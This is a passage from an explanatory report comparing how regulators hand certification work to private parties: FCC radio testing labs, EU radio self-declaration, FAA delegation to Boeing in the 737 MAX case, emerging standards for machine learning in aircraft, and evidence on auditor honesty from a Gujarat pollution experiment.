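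In May 2025 the FCC barred certifiers, laboratories and accreditation bodies owned, controlled or directed by "prohibited entities". *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (FCC, 2025) defines these to include foreign adversary governments and companies on several federal security lists, and counts a 10 percent stake as ownership. Every certifier, laboratory and accreditation body must certify that it has no such ties and report any shareholder with 5 percent or more. The ban also covers laboratories that test equipment for self-declaration.

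By the end of April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost recognition or failed to obtain it. Some, such as UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), carried the names of well-known Western testing companies. Telecompaper's *FCC bars Chinese test lab from delivering US certification testing* reported that the FCC also moved to withdraw recognition from SLG-CPC Test Laboratory in Dongguan over its conduct, after investigators obtained an admission about several of its submissions.

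In April 2026 the FCC adopted rules that favour laboratories in the United States and in countries that give American laboratories equal treatment. Devices tested there go through a faster queue for pre-approval guidance, and fewer types of equipment need that guidance. Most of the rules took effect on 15 June, according to the FCC (2026).

The shorter list departs from the original programme, in which a type of device left the guidance list when its test method was ready. Now a certifier may be able to approve a device without guidance if a laboratory in Ohio tested it, but need guidance if a laboratory in Shenzhen ran the same test. The FCC justified the difference partly on the ground that it can compel American laboratories to answer its questions. It also argued that the new technologies on the list are at particular risk of design theft.

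Some companies wanted the FCC to focus on how laboratories and certifiers behaved instead of where they were located. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, urged the FCC to concentrate on testing and on checks of products on the market, and to investigate any certifier that approved products without proper tests. These measures would catch false reports and products that break the rules, but not a laboratory that measures accurately and passes a product's design to a competitor.

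The FCC also ordered changes to its market checks. Certifiers had found it awkward to meet the 5 percent quota within a calendar year, because they could not know until December how many approvals they would issue. The new procedures are to fix this problem, let certifiers report uncooperative manufacturers, and make serious cases of noncompliance public.

On 29 October 2026 the commission went further and voted to bar all laboratories and certifiers in countries, including China, that deny equal treatment to American laboratories. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. The ban is due to take effect in December 2028, according to *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The FCC presents the policy as a return to older practice. It says that for decades it accepted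 testing and certification only from the United States and countries with mutual recognition agreements, until the Obama administration abandoned that condition.

Replacing the Chinese laboratories will be hard. They tested more than 82 percent of the new devices approved in 2025, while American laboratories tested about 4 percent. Without the Chinese laboratories, those elsewhere would have to do more than five times as much testing as they did that year to handle the same number of devices. A clear test method makes the work easier to move, but a new laboratory still needs test chambers, instruments and trained staff.

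### Self-declaration under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive

In the United States, a mature standard lets a private certifier approve a mobile phone without consulting the government. In the EU, a mature standard can remove the need for a certifier, because Article 17 of the Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU) allows a manufacturer, under certain conditions, to sell a phone based on its own assessment.

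Whether a maker may assess its own product depends on the requirement. For safety and electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices disturb one another, it always may. For the efficient use of radio frequencies, and for certain additional requirements that the European Commission can activate for particular kinds of equipment, it may do so only if it fully applies harmonised standards listed in the Official Journal. If it applies them only in part, or if none exist, it has to involve a notified body. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for some systems.

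The maker can then ask the notified body to examine the design and issue a certificate for that type of product, or to approve and monitor the maker's quality system.

| Type of device | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk device with settled tests | Maker declares compliance | Maker may declare compliance |
| Higher-risk device with settled tests | Private certifier approves it | Maker may declare compliance if it applies the harmonised standards in full |
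| Device without settled tests | Private certifier approves it with FCC guidance | Notified body assesses the requirements that lack a standard |

The American and EU systems both call for more outside scrutiny when no agreed test exists. American certifiers take the hardest questions to one office, whose answers can apply to all of them. Notified bodies in the EU have a coordination group, but each body has to decide its own cases.

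### Cybersecurity requirements without a standard

The directive's cybersecurity requirements show what happens under the EU rule when standards are late. The Commission activated three of these requirements through Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30, adopted in October 2021.

- Internet-connected radio equipment must not harm networks or misuse their resources.
- Connected devices, toys, childcare equipment and wearables that can process personal data must have safeguards for privacy.
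- Connected devices that let people transfer money or virtual currency must have features that protect against fraud.

These requirements are about as general as the safety objectives for kettles. For example, a smart speaker might encrypt its recordings but let anyone in the house play them back, and it is unclear from the law's wording whether that protects the user's privacy.

The requirements were due to apply from 1 August 2024. In 2022 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the harmonised standards, but the work took longer than planned. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444 therefore postponed the requirements to 1 August 2025.

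The three-part standard series EN 18031 came out in 2024. The Commission listed it in the Official Journal on 30 January 2025, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138. If the Commission had kept the original date for the requirements, makers would have had no listed standard to rely on for the first six months and would have needed a notified body for every device covered, from fitness trackers to connected doorbells.

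EN 18031 is more precise than the law, but it leaves more to judgement than a radio emission limit does. The maker identifies what the device must protect, such as passwords, encryption keys and location data. The maker then works through decision trees on access control, secure updates, secure storage and other mechanisms, and justifies its answer at each branch. An assessor reviews the reasoning, checks that the maker has left nothing out and tests whether the mechanisms work. Each assessment ends in a pass, a fail or a finding that the requirement does not apply. Two assessors following the same steps may still disagree about whether a justification is good enough.

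The Commission was not fully satisfied with the standards, and it restricted the presumption of conformity in several ways.

- **Passwords:** A device gets no presumption if it lets the user go without setting and using a password.
- **Children's products:** For toys and childcare equipment, the access-control clauses give no presumption unless parents or guardians can control access.
- **Money:** For devices that handle money, the criteria for secure updates give no presumption, because the Commission did not consider the methods they list sufficient on their own.
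- **Explanatory text:** The sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" carry no presumption either.

A maker can therefore follow EN 18031 fully and still need a notified body. For a payment device, for example, the notified body has to judge whether the update mechanism protects users well enough against fraud, a point on which the Commission found the standard inadequate.

When standards are missing or incomplete, notified bodies get more work and less guidance. The FCC originally took the opposite approach and gave private certifiers only the cases with settled tests. The EU's reasoning is understandable, because without an agreed test, an independent specialist is probably a better judge of a product than the company selling it. But specialists can disagree, and the maker chooses and pays the notified body, so it can look for a lenient one.

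The directive limits this kind of shopping. A maker that applies for a type examination must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder to hide a refusal, but the next notified body can't tell from them whether the refusal was right.

Some makers can avoid the problem by changing the product. The maker of a connected lamp can require every user to set a password, apply the rest of the standard in full, and then declare compliance itself. The maker of a payment device has no such option until the Commission accepts better criteria for secure updates.

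## Aircraft: certification partly delegated to manufacturers

When a standard is missing, an aircraft maker negotiates the test with its regulator, whereas a maker of radio equipment in the EU turns to a notified body. In the United States, the aircraft regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then lets the maker's own employees do much of the checking. Even so, the government keeps a larger share of the work than it does for radios. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are heavily involved in developing aircraft audits, collecting the evidence and judging it.

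### From a safety rule to a test

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get the type certificate, the maker must show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards. Some of these are easy to check. For example, everyone aboard a full airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds. Others are broad, such as the requirement that trained pilots can "safely perform all of the tasks" the cockpit equipment is intended for.

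For many broad rules, the FAA publishes an advisory circular describing a means of compliance, which is a way of meeting the rule that the agency will accept. A manufacturer may propose a different means. Circulars often rely on industry standards. In one, the FAA recognises ARP4754A, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE International for developing aircraft systems.

If the maker wants to depart from a circular, it and the FAA can record what they agree in an issue paper. The FAA has to close every issue paper before it certifies the aircraft. If the regulations have no adequate standard for a novel feature, the FAA writes a special condition, which is an extra legal requirement for that design. These procedures leave unsettled questions to the regulator, as does the FCC's guidance on new radio equipment.

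Boeing's 787 needed special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries, which the FAA issued in 2007. The FAA had identified the hazard but accepted a bad estimate of the risk from Boeing, which calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 batteries failed on two aircraft within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such failures would have been about 1 in 20,000.

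### One in a billion flight hours

When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, its rule on aircraft systems required any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and they divided the allowance equally:

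10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The number 100 was arbitrary. Less severe failures have looser limits.

| Severity of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
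| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

The last column concerns design mistakes, especially in software. Engineers don't assign these mistakes a probability because they don't occur at random, the way a wire breaks. The worse a software failure would be, the more rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the software, with level A the strictest.

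The limit of one in a billion is as exact as the FCC's 100 microvolts per metre, but no laboratory can measure whether an aircraft meets it. To show by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that an aircraft meets the limit, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of failure instead.

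1. They list what each system does and how it could fail.
2. They judge how severe each failure would be, which determines the limit.
3. They work out which faults would have to occur together to cause the failure, combine the probabilities and compare the result with the limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a catastrophe would occur only if two sensors failed in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the limit. But if 1 percent of sensor failures have a cause, such as ice, that disables both sensors, the probability is at least 10⁻⁷, which is 100 times the limit.

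Severity ratings also matter, and they often depend on what engineers expect the pilots to do. If engineers assume that the crew will notice a fault and correct it in time, they may rate an otherwise catastrophic failure as hazardous, which makes its maximum allowed probability 100 times higher.

### Employees who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to "a qualified private person". The FAA has long appointed individual designees, such as engineers authorized to approve structural calculations. Some are independent consultants, but others work for the manufacturer whose designs they approve.

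Under a newer arrangement, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a whole organisation. The company sets up a unit, chooses its members and manages them. According to The Air Current, the members of Boeing's unit are Boeing employees who approve items on the FAA's behalf.

The unit members work for the company that is waiting to sell the aircraft, so they are not independent auditors. The FAA requires the company to protect them from undue pressure, but their careers still depend on their employer.

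The case for delegation is that the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and a regulator would struggle to hire enough people with the same knowledge. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that most aviation authorities delegate to manufacturers and that, with adequate oversight, extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety. The FAA set up the review team after the second 737 MAX crash, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities.

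### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor led software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s, might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling requirements. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when it was too high relative to the airflow.

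Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended the system to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall. At low speeds, MCAS could move the stabiliser much further. The review team found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expansion.

Boeing's safety assessment rated the MCAS failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, so the limit on its probability was 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly). With that factor, the failure itself could occur as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The review team objected that the factor came from guidance for choosing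 flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

Boeing also assumed that airline pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds. It based this prediction on a delay used in flight testing. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to wait before correcting a fault, often allowing 1 second to recognise it and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome that movement.

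A test pilot knows which fault is coming, but an airline pilot may face several alarms without knowing the cause. The review team found no studies supporting the 4-second figure and traced the 3-second reaction time to guidance from 1968. In FAA studies, private pilots took many seconds and sometimes minutes to respond to malfunctions. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

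*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes a simulator test that gave Boeing a warning. A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the outcome catastrophic. At low speeds, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about 9 seconds.

### What the FAA delegated

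Before the detailed work starts, a manufacturer writes certification plans describing how it will show compliance. The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA unit accept about 40 percent of the MAX plans, and delegated more as the project went on. The review team had not seen other ODAs accept their own plans as a general practice. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, but later delegated them too.

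About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA organisation. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. These engineers had to audit Boeing and also review the certification work that the FAA had not delegated. Some were new and had little experience of airworthiness work.

Even a larger staff would have found MCAS hard to understand from the paperwork. Boeing described it in fragments across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of how severe failures would be, and the assumptions about pilots were in Boeing's internal papers. Information on MCAS was also removed from the draft operating manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the system.

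The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that ODA personnel were independent enough.

The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, was harsher. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's main themes.

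### Outdated standards, concealment or pressure

Boeing and the FAA followed the process, which is evidence that the standards were at fault. When a company changes an existing model, it can leave unaffected parts under older requirements. Some elements of the MAX dated back to the original 737, certified in 1967. The sensors that measure the nose's angle to the airflow had not changed, so the process did not focus on them, even though a faulty reading could have dangerous new consequences because of MCAS.

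The guidance on system safety was also old. An advisory group had recommended changes in 2001, but the FAA did not adopt a revised rule until 2024. The new rule explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. This would not necessarily have stopped MCAS from relying on one sensor, because Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, not catastrophic. Boeing also used the same basic assumptions about pilots on other models that had no comparable crashes. Better rules would have helped, but someone still had to question how Boeing applied them to MCAS.

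There is strong evidence that Boeing withheld information. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training board about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only pilot charged, but Boeing's admission stands. The review team believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. The analysis for that paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

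Yet the FAA knew something about MCAS. Some of its staff may have been briefed on it, and the agency itself chose to delegate the safety documents, giving up its best chance to learn more. Concealment explains the gaps in the FAA's knowledge better than it explains that choice.

Boeing had a commercial motive to play down MCAS. According to the House committee, it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The FAA's own interviews with unit members also led it to demand corrective action. This evidence shows a poor working environment, but not that pressure changed a particular finding on MCAS.

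Weak oversight seems the best explanation for why certification missed the problem. The FAA could have challenged Boeing's assumptions in an issue paper under the existing rules, but it had too few experienced engineers and left too much of the work to Boeing. The review team thought that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But the team was judging with hindsight, and an overworked FAA engineer might also have accepted the 4-second figure because it came from the agency's own guidance.

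### What the 2020 act took back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act kept the ODA system but limited what the FAA may delegate. For critical design features of airliners, the agency must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment. If the FAA had treated MCAS as critical, this rule would have required the agency itself to examine the 4-second assumption.

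Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA approves the employees whom airliner manufacturers choose for their ODA units and assigns them advisers. A manager who interferes with these employees' work can face a civil penalty. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that the act also strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing.

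Government testing is not a complete safeguard either. A separate Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX. A regulator that resumes making a judgement it had delegated must also control how it collects the evidence. That requires specialists in human behaviour, and the review team had found very few of them among the FAA's certification staff.

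The act created an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and ODA. The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the ODA unit to reduce interference, but managers could still affect its members' salaries and furlough rankings, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024). An engineer in the unit could therefore still have had reason to worry that delaying an aircraft would affect their pay.

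In *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, Gates (2021) reported that the inspector general believed the FAA needed to do more than it had done since the crashes. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it would complete them by 2025. Two are still open, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft so that it deals with new technology in old designs, which was a central problem with the MAX.

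### Boeing's authority in 2025 and 2026

After the crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. Boeing kept its ODA throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from 1 June 2025.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency. FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in quality.

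Over eight months of alternating weeks, inspectors found similar production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, according to FAA (2026). From 20 July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue them for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. This comparison is better evidence than a general assurance that Boeing has improved, because both checked the same production lines over the same period. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and that its authority depended on the outcome, so its employees may have been unusually careful.

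Airways explains that, under the decision, Boeing certifies individual aircraft and not the 737 MAX or 787 designs. The decision therefore does not cover the kind of judgement that failed with MCAS. The employee who issues an airworthiness certificate checks, among other things, whether the aircraft matches an FAA-approved design. If that design included a dangerous version of MCAS, every MAX that matched it would have the same flaw.

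### Machine learning in aircraft

Programmers write conventional aviation software to meet written requirements, and reviewers trace each part of the code back to a requirement. A neural network that recognises runways in camera images learns from examples instead, and nobody can trace its millions of internal numbers to individual requirements. The existing software standards therefore don't fit it well.

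SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, have been working on this problem together since 2019 and are drafting a standard numbered ARP6983 / ED-324. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes an approach that treats a model and the data processing it needs as one unit. The developer sets requirements for the unit's performance and data quality, and must produce more evidence when a failure would be more serious.

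The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change in service. It will also stop at development assurance level C, so manufacturers cannot use it for models that need level A or B because their failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

The draft mainly regulates how a developer builds and checks a model. The acceptable error rate has to come from the requirements for each aircraft system, so someone still has to decide how often a runway detector may miss a runway, and in what weather. The first edition also leaves out information security and human factors, so it would not settle how quickly a pilot should notice that the detector is wrong.

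The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the two bodies hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans a separate report on human factors for the same date and, by mid-2027, further documents on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

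The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

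In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its last planned concept paper on AI and took comments on it until August. The draft extends EASA's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with little or no human intervention. It shows what evidence the agency may eventually want, but it is guidance and not yet a binding rule.

Until these documents are ready, an applicant has to agree with the regulator on the evidence case by case, through special conditions, issue papers or their European equivalents. EASA (2026) advises authorities to hold early, non-binding talks with applicants. Before the two sides discuss a route to approval, the applicant should describe what the system is for, where it may operate, what data it uses, what the human does and how the applicant will monitor it in service.

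*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, still found uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence. Manufacturers have practical reasons to want an answer. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, mentions seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

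The first approvals are likely to be for modest functions. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) names systems that warn pilots when they may run off the end of the runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. A false runway warning may lead a pilot to abandon a safe landing, but the software does not take over the controls as MCAS did.

EASA says that an AI tool used on the ground may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft a list of the requirements that apply to a new part, then check every entry and confirm that none are missing. If the engineer relied on the list for safety work without that check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

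## What outsourcing needs besides a clear standard

Standards for both radios and aircraft set exact numeric limits, yet the US government lets private companies certify radios while it keeps much of aircraft certification for itself. A precise standard is therefore not enough to determine who should check compliance. A comparison of nine industries suggests other reasons governments conduct audits themselves, and studies of pollution and factory auditors show what can go wrong when the company being audited picks or pays the auditor.

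### Nine audit regimes compared

Stein and colleagues compared eight American audit regimes and a European one that covers large online platforms. They rated each regime low, medium or high on seven factors. Most of the factors are hard to measure directly, so they used rough proxies.

| Factor | Proxy | Radio devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of ISO standards and share still in development | Low | Medium |
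| Harm to outsiders | Closest event in the UK's National Risk Register | Low | Medium |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | Low | Medium |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | Low | High |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium | High |
| Sensitivity of the information | Strictest government restrictions on it | High | High |
| Specialist skill | Typical salary | Low | Medium |

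The Herfindahl index measures an industry's concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so an industry of ten equal companies scores 1,000. Concentration matters because a public body can deal with a few large manufacturers more easily than with thousands of small ones. The other factors mostly concern how much damage a bad audit could do and how hard it would be to notice. If an aircraft auditor makes a mistake, hundreds of people may die, and another auditor may need flight tests to find it. A bad radio approval usually causes interference, and a laboratory can repeat the test in a chamber.

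The study turns these factors into three steps for deciding who should audit.

1. Judge how critical the audit is, from the level and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. For less critical audits, ask who has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large number of audits favours private auditors.
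3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

In the first step, the study would let companies select their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised. It therefore treats a standard procedure as necessary but not sufficient for outsourcing.

### The scores and the staff

Stein and colleagues calculated an average score for each regime by counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The table follows their ranking of the regimes from most to least public involvement. The third column shows the number of ISO standards in development divided by the number already published. A dash means the study has no usable figure.

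| Regime | Average score | Standards in development ÷ published | Estimated public staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 0.23 | 36 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 0.08 | 1,822 |
| Medical device software | 2.29 | 0.43 | 1,207 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | – | 50 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | 0.30 | – |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 0.30 | 11 |
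| Radio devices | 1.43 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Companies' annual accounts | 1.43 | 0.37 | 2 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | – | 30 |

The average scores follow public involvement closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

Staffing differs even more than the scores do. Aviation has about 1,800 public employees on audit-related work, and radio has about 8. Part of the gap reflects the size of the industries, but by the study's revenue figures, aviation still has about 29 of these employees per billion dollars of US revenue, compared with about 0.8 for radio.

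These counts are rough. The researchers often knew only how many people worked in an office, so they assumed the staff were divided equally among its tasks. About 1,370 of the aviation staff belong to the FAA's Flight Standards service, whose work includes inspection and surveillance, and only about 450 to the service that certifies aircraft. For company accounts, the study counts two officials who oversee the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that supervises auditors, but leaves out the board's staff.

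The study also estimates that only 28 percent of the radio staff are technical, and concludes that a regulator overseeing private auditors can rely more on generalists. The estimate is based on the assumption that an FCC laboratory that "manages" a programme has few technical employees. That assumption is probably wrong, because the FCC's engineers answer the hardest technical questions for every private certifier.

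### Do immature standards explain public auditing?

Immature standards do not appear to be the main reason for public auditing. If they were, regimes with a higher ratio of standards still in development would have more public involvement. Across the seven regimes that have a ratio, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.16, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction. Radio fits the explanation, with a ratio of 0.05 and mostly private auditing. Aviation's ratio is nearly as low, at 0.08, but the government does far more of the work. Private firms audit company accounts even though the ratio there is 0.37.

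This is some evidence that a mature standard is not sufficient for outsourcing, but the ratio is a poor measure of maturity. A field may have many standards in development because it lacks them or because it keeps improving good ones. Some of these industries also follow rules that ISO doesn't write, such as American accounting rules, the FCC's emission limits and the FAA's airworthiness rules. The accounting figure is therefore weak evidence about whether auditors have clear rules to apply.

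The comparison between radio and aviation is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the ratio. Both industries have detailed requirements and long experience of testing, but they differ in how much harm a mistake can do and how easily someone can check the result. A laboratory can measure a radio's emissions, whereas certifying an aircraft depends partly on judging whether assumptions are sound.

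The study rates the sensitivity of information as high in both industries because export controls may apply, so sensitivity does not explain the difference. The FCC still let private laboratories see radio designs, and began barring laboratories over ties to hostile governments only in 2025.

The maturity of a standard may better explain when a regulator hands over a particular type of work. Stein and colleagues report that in several industries, including medical devices and aviation, public bodies first learned from access to companies' information, then wrote more standardised guidelines and gradually left more auditing to private firms. The FCC followed the same sequence with new types of radio equipment.

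### How far to trust the comparison

With nine cases and seven factors, many explanations would fit the data. The researchers also based the cut-offs between low, medium and high partly on the same nine cases, and they acknowledge the categories are somewhat arbitrary.

Some of the study's proxies are only loosely related to what they are supposed to measure. The study uses the risk of an accident involving dangerous goods to estimate the harm that medical software could do. It also treats longer ISO standards as a sign of greater uncertainty, although a long standard may simply describe a well-understood test in detail.

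The study does not always apply its own cut-offs either. It rates uncertainty as low for radio and medium for aviation, although radio has about 5,000 relevant pages of standards and aviation has about 3,450. Under its rule, anything over 2,000 pages is at least medium. Radio's Herfindahl index of 557 should also make its market concentration medium instead of low. With both corrections, radio's average rises from 1.43 to 1.71, which is still well below aviation's.

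A more serious limit, which the study acknowledges, is that it describes who does the audits but not whether they work. It ranks aviation as one of the most public regimes, though the FAA had left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Governments may also have settled on a poor arrangement for political or historical reasons, so the fact that they audit nuclear plants themselves does not prove that they should.

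For advanced AI, the study gives a score range of 1.7 to 2.86. The lower end falls between credit ratings and the cybersecurity of defence contractors, and the upper end is above nuclear cybersecurity. The range is wide because six of the seven factors could have either of two ratings. For example, the potential harm and the sensitivity of the information could each be low or high. Market concentration is high under the assumption that two developers each have a quarter of the market and four each have an eighth.

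A government cannot use such a wide range to decide whether to treat AI like credit ratings or like nuclear plants. The study recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations. That recommendation depends on AI belonging near the top of the range, at least for those tests.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of the study's seven factors measures whether auditors are honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested this directly.

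Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The standards set numerical limits, such as a maximum of 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic metre of boiler smoke.

The system also had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

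The plants nevertheless chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator seldom looked closely at the reports because it believed they were useless. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these private audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system and left the others under the old one. The reform changed four things.

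- **Choice:** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment:** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Rechecking:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

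Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants still under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the readings from rechecks were above it. An unusually large share of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

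| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as meeting the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the college would recheck, so some may really have been cleaner on the day of the audit, which could account for part of the 29 percent. But this is unlikely to explain the effect of the reform, because plants in both groups knew their audit dates.

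Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system, so the reform did not work just by attracting better auditors.

### The effect on pollution

The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and they found no significant change in air pollution.

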